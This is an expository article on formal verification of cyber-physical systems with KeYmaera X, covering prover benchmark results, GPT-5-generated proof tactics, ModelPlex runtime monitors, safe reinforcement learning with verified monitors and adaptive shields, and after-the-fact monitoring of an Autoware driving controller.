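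### How much the prover can do alone

Proving hybrid systems correct is undecidable in general, so no program can settle every case, and the useful question is how often automation succeeds on realistic problems. ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition between verification tools, tests this in three modes. In scripted mode the prover receives a tactic written for the problem. In hints mode it receives some facts about the design, such as loop invariants. In automatic mode it gets only the model and the property. Mitsch and colleagues report these results for KeYmaera X in 2026:

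| Problem set | Problems | Proved with scripts | Proved with hints | Proved automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small design examples | 61 | 60 | 49 | 50 |
| Nonlinear continuous models | 141 | 101 | 56 | 85 |
| Hybrid games | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Case studies | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

In 2026 the prover solved fewer nonlinear problems with hints than without them, whereas in 2025 it had proved 96 with hints and 59 automatically. The result with hints fell because a change to the command-line interface stopped the prover from falling back on full automation when a user's tactic failed. The 2026 figure is therefore weak evidence about the value of hints. The rise in automatic proofs from 59 to 85 is a real improvement, which Mitsch and colleagues attribute to simpler automation tactics, better generation of invariants and the use of several arithmetic solvers at once. This last change restores some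 of the parallelism that the developers had given up for tactics.

The case studies, which involve trains, aircraft and robots, are closer to what engineers need. Automation proved five of the eight, the same number as in 2025. The other three have more complicated arithmetic and still needed scripts written by hand, which run in about nine seconds on average.

### Proofs written by language models

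A language model may now do this work. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026), Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, including Mitsch and Platzer, had OpenAI's GPT-5 write invariants and tactics for KeYmaera X to check. Few Bellerophon proofs are available online for a model to learn from, so the prompts include a guide to the language.

GPT-5 first analyses the problem in general terms, such as who controls what and how the system behaves in different situations. It then proposes a tactic, and KeYmaera X runs it. If the proof is incomplete, GPT-5 reads the prover's output, summarises its findings, suggests what to try next and starts another round. Each problem had a budget of 24 dollars, spread over eight runs.

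The five test problems were a train with air brakes, a reactor coolant system, a chemical reaction, an oscillator, and a predator-prey population. The prover's existing automation solved none of them. GPT-5 solved two when it received the full list of its earlier attempts, and all five when it worked from its own summaries. A human expert had needed three days to prove the coolant problem. One set of four parallel GPT-5 runs took 47 minutes and cost about seven dollars.

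In the predator and prey problem, a forest department can add animals at unpredictable intervals and must keep both populations above a minimum forever. The insight the model has to supply is that if the department tops up both populations to their equilibrium, where neither changes, it can wait for any length of time. GPT-5 turned this insight into a 49-line tactic and a loop invariant that each population stays between its minimum and its equilibrium value.

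The tactic contains several apparently pointless steps that introduce the fact 1 = 1. They work around a bug in KeYmaera X that blocked a legitimate proof step on certain goals. The workaround could not make the proof unsound, because the kernel still checked every step. The tactic also sends its arithmetic to Z3, so a reader has to trust that solver, just as they would for a proof by a human.

Kabra and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a harder task, in which it also had to find a control strategy and the starting conditions under which that strategy succeeds. The user described the desired strategy in ordinary language, and Z3 or KeYmaera X checked the result. This worked for four of the five problems. Without the initial planning step, GPT-5 still produced verified strategies for three problems, but one was not the strategy the user had asked for. The provers could confirm that it was safe but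 could not check it against the user's English description.

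## A learning controller: what a checked proof does and does not guarantee

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, a set of slides on joint work with Fulton, Platzer asks, "Why would our program not work if we have a proof?" He answers that the proof may be wrong or the model may not be accurate enough. KeYmaera X and its small kernel address the first problem, while Fulton and Platzer's work on safe learning from 2018 and 2019 addresses the second.

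### From the proof to the car

Take again the car that drives at 10 m/s towards an obstacle and decides once a second whether to accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s². If it accelerates for a second and then brakes, it covers 11 + 14.4 = 25.4 metres before it stops, so it may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least that far away. For a gap d, speed v, reaction time T, acceleration A and braking rate B, the rule is:

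`v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2·B) ≤ d`

At 30 metres the model permits both actions, and at 20 metres only braking. The safety proof covers every permitted choice but does not show which is better, so it also covers a car that always brakes, which is safe but useless. Another program can make the choice, and it does not need to be verified as long as something checks each of its choices against the model.

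The aircraft system ACAS X shows why engineers want this division. It takes its advice from a table of precomputed decisions, and according to Platzer, writing them all into a hybrid program would have produced about half a trillion cases. His group and its partners instead proved a general symbolic model safe and separately compared the table with that model.

If a controller makes its decisions on the road, its behavior must be compared with the model there too. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive runtime monitors from a hybrid program. A monitor checks whether at least one run of the model leads from the earlier observed state to the later one. Because only one such run has to exist, the condition is written using the ⟨α⟩ formulas of dL. The prover breaks down the program with its usual axioms until only arithmetic remains. It cannot finish the proof, because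 the arithmetic contains values that are unknown until the car is moving. The remaining arithmetic is the monitor, and the prover proves that it is the right condition to check.

There are two kinds. A controller monitor checks a decision before the car carries it out. For the simple car that either accelerates or coasts, with a plus sign marking the new values, it is:

`(a⁺ = A ∨ a⁺ = 0) ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ p⁺ = p`

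The controller may choose either acceleration but may not alter the speed or position by decree. A model monitor also checks the motion that follows. If the car accelerated for t seconds, the measurements have to satisfy:

`t ≥ 0 ∧ a⁺ = A ∧ v⁺ = v + A·t ∧ p⁺ = p + v·t + A·t²/2`

No real car will satisfy these equations exactly, so a practical model must allow for disturbances. Platzer's bouncing ball model has a similar problem. It assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and a real ball would violate both of the model's monitors.

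The formulas also assume exact real arithmetic, which processors do not provide. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) closed this gap in *VeriPhy*, using a chain of three provers to turn a verified model into machine code for the controller's checks and the monitors. They tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs do not show that the physical model is faithful, so the monitors check that during operation.

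### Learning within the permitted actions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that pay off. Ordinary reinforcement learning offers no guarantee of safety, least of all early in training, when the program has to try bad actions to discover that they are bad. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, add the two monitors to the learning loop and call the method justified speculative control. Each round goes as follows:

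1. The model monitor compares the previous state, the last action and the current state.
2. If they fit the model, the controller monitor removes every action that the proof does not cover, and the learner chooses from the rest.
3. If they do not fit, the learner may choose any action at all.
4. The car carries out the action, and the learner updates its estimates from the result.

The program could learn freely in a simulator, with the monitor added only when the car goes on the road. Platzer considers this simpler but expects worse driving, because the program would have learned without anything vetoing its choices. Training with the monitor also gives earlier feedback, since the program learns at once that accelerating was a mistake and doesn't have to trace a later crash back to it. But the program may come to rely on the monitor and never learn what to do outside the permitted actions.

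The third step lifts the restrictions when observation contradicts the model. Fulton and Platzer's reason is that the restrictions come from that model. Their slides give the example of an obstacle, missing from the model, that blocks a path the model treats as safe. If turning is the only way to avoid the obstacle, a rule that permits only modelled actions could cause the crash. This justifies considering other actions, but it doesn't ensure that the learner will choose a good one, and an inexperienced learner may just as easily accelerate as turn.

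They therefore tried a variant that, when conditions fall outside the model, gives the learner more reward the closer the measurements come to the model's predictions. This encourages the learner to return to conditions that the proof covers, but no theorem guarantees that the variant is safe.

The theorem they did prove concerns the second step. If the system starts in a permitted state and the differential equations correctly describe the outcome of every permitted action, every state the learner reaches is safe, including during training. With a known safe fallback, the result extends to the finished driving policy. The theorem holds for any reinforcement learning algorithm, because the proof does not depend on how the learner chooses actions. The theorem also assumes the learner can observe the whole state directly, which a real car with cameras and radar cannot do.

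### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. The safety property is that the two never collide, and the car also does badly if it drops so far back that it loses the leader. The learner used Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state. After training, they started the car from every initial state in which a collision was avoidable, 12,848 in all, and counted the outcomes. In a second version, the simulator had a 5% chance of suddenly moving the cars two units closer together, which the model does not allow for. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

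| Simulator | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With sudden shifts | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With sudden shifts | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The theorem implies zero crashes, so that result mainly confirms that the program implements the method correctly. The five crashes in the second version are more informative because the theorem does not apply there. A small violation of the model did not cause widespread failure, at least in this simulator.

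The monitored car still drove poorly, losing the leader from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer's figures show that it fell behind more often than the car trained by ordinary learning, although they write the opposite. It followed steadily from more states, 473 against 72, and they take this as a sign that the monitors speed up learning. The comparison is weak evidence for that because the ordinary learner hardly improved, crashing from 10,644 states after 1,000 training steps and from 10,492 after 100,000.

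They also compared the basic method with the variant that rewards a return to the model. With a 5% chance of a shift, there were three crashes without the extra reward and two with it. At 25% the figures were 18 and 16, and at 50% they were 41 and 34. The reductions are encouraging, but they amount to a few states in one simple simulator.

### A correct proof and weak brakes

Now suppose the obstacle is exactly 25.4 metres away and the brakes, worn or wet, deliver only 4 m/s². The rule permits acceleration. After one second the car is travelling at 12 m/s and has 14.4 metres left, but it needs 18 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 5.4 m/s, roughly 19 km/h. Every step of the proof is correct, but the theorem assumes a car that brakes at 5 m/s², and this one doesn't.

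The trustworthiness of the prover still matters. Suppose a faulty prover had accepted the naive rule from the start of the background section, which compares the gap with the current braking distance of 10 metres. The monitor derived from that proof would let the car accelerate with the obstacle 20 metres away, and the car would crash even though its brakes worked perfectly. The model monitor would detect nothing unusual, because the car would move exactly as the model predicts. Checking the car against the model can reveal that the model is wrong, but not that a theorem about the model is false. A sound kernel and correct answers from the arithmetic solvers protect against that error.

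It does not address the others. Suppose a sensor adds a constant 3.4 metres to the distance, so an obstacle at 22 metres appears to be at 25.4. The rule again permits acceleration and the car crashes. The readings shrink at the rate the model predicts, so the model monitor may not detect the error either. A specification can also leave out something that matters. If the property is only that the car stays behind the obstacle, that property still holds when the car brakes hard and a lorry hits it from behind.

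Monitoring does detect the weak brakes, but too late to prevent a collision. After one second of braking, the model predicts a speed of 7 m/s and the sensors measure 8 m/s. The obstacle is then 4.4 metres away, and the car needs 8 metres to stop. A faster monitor would not have helped, because the weakness can be detected only once the car brakes, and when braking began the car was already 3.6 metres too close to stop in time.

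Mitsch and Platzer recognise this limit. In their design, a violation triggers a fallback action such as braking. They can guarantee that the fallback is safe only if engineers know in advance how far the real system may depart from the model and leave enough margin. Without such a bound, the fallback is the earliest possible attempt to reduce the danger. Without further assumptions, a monitor can also miss a departure that happens between sensor readings.

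A larger margin lets the car accelerate less often, and a margin that covered every possible fault would seldom let it accelerate at all. In the car model in *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer allow for a disturbance that may strengthen the acceleration as well as weaken the brakes. With a disturbance of up to 1 m/s² in either direction, their rule would require more than 32.6 metres, where the original requires 25.4.

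### Several models at once

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer reduce this drawback by starting with several candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The learner may take only actions that are safe in all of them, and it discards a model as soon as an observation contradicts it. With one model for brakes of 5 m/s² and another for 4 m/s², the car at first needs 29 metres before it may accelerate. Braking briefly on an empty road shows which model is wrong, and an extended version of the algorithm favours such informative actions. To create the candidates, Fulton and Platzer wrote programs that change a model, its controller and its Bellerophon proof together, for example by adding a disturbance or by making a stationary obstacle move in a circle. In a cruise-control simulation with an unknown error in the acceleration, the new method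 had no crashes during 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for justified speculative control.

The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is accurate. If the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the car may crash before it rules out both models, and after it rules them out, the basic algorithm no longer restricts its actions. Fulton and Platzer also proved that the learner will almost surely find the accurate model, provided that in every state some safe action would rule out each wrong model. This condition is demanding because a stationary car cannot test its brakes. In the experiments, they translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the simulations lacked the unbroken chain of proofs that VeriPhy provides.

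### Learning the limits while driving

A list of candidates only crudely describes brakes whose strength could be any number in a range. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, including Platzer, 2025) replaces the list with bounds that tighten during operation. A shield is a monitor that overrides a learner's unsafe actions. In the paper's introductory example, a train must stop before a given point and follows the same basic rule for acceleration as the car.

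In the adaptive version, the train's real acceleration is θ·u + φ, where u is the acceleration the controller requests and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield keeps bounds on both constants and assumes the weakest braking those bounds allow. In the car example, if φ is known to be zero and θ lies between 0.8 and 1, a request to brake at 5 m/s² is guaranteed to produce at least 4 m/s², so the car needs 29 metres. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.9, the braking rate is at least 4.5 m/s² and 27 metres are enough.

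The proof in dL covers all values of the constants within the bounds, so it does not have to be repeated while the train is moving. The designer must also show that better information can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, and must justify each rule for calculating bounds from measurements. Because the measurements are noisy, an unlucky series could produce a wrong bound. The overall guarantee is therefore probabilistic, whereas a dL safety theorem covers every run. Feng and colleagues let the learner decide how to use the small probability of error that the designer permits.

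This approach handles the weak brakes well if the designer has anticipated them. The train example assumes that requested and actual acceleration have a linear relationship, that the constants do not change, and that the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a known spread. If the brakes faded as they heated up, the constants would change, and earlier measurements would support a bound that was no longer true. Another example allows the slope of the track to vary with position, but it needs a known limit on how quickly the slope can change.

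### Checking existing driving software

Fulton and Platzer's experiments used small programs written for the purpose. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applied the same idea to a controller in Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving vehicles. The controller steers the vehicle and sets its speed so that it follows a planned route. It does not learn, but it is too complicated to verify directly.

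Ishii adapted Bohrer and colleagues' simpler 2019 model of a ground robot and proved two properties in KeYmaera X. First, the robot stays within a narrow band around the arc that leads to its next target point, and its speed is within a set range whenever it arrives. Second, from any reachable state in which the robot is moving towards the point, some sequence of control choices will bring it there. Ishii had to write new proofs because the old ones used tactics that recent versions of the prover no longer offer.

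The monitoring took place after the event. Ishii wrote the checks by hand, following the ModelPlex approach, and ran them on recordings of 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, each attempted in two simulators. The recordings yielded roughly 2,000 to 2,800 overlapping stretches of driving per simulator. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the results were:

| Outcome | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
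|---|---|---|
| Fitted the model and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Fitted the model but missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Violated the model but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Violated the model and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

Ishii concludes from the second row that the monitoring is sound, because the vehicle reached its target whenever a stretch fitted the model. The row was also empty for every other tolerance in the study. This is good evidence about these recordings, but it does not follow from the proof, which establishes only that some sequence of choices reaches the target, not that Autoware will make those choices.

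The proof did not apply to about a sixth of the stretches in the simple simulator and more than a fifth in the detailed one, because the vehicle violated the model or never met its starting conditions. The percentages exclude tasks that failed without leaving a recording, seven in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one. The checks are fast enough to run while a vehicle is driving, but Ishii has not yet used them to override the controller. The proved properties concern following a route, so a vehicle can satisfy them and still hit a stationary lorry. Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work.
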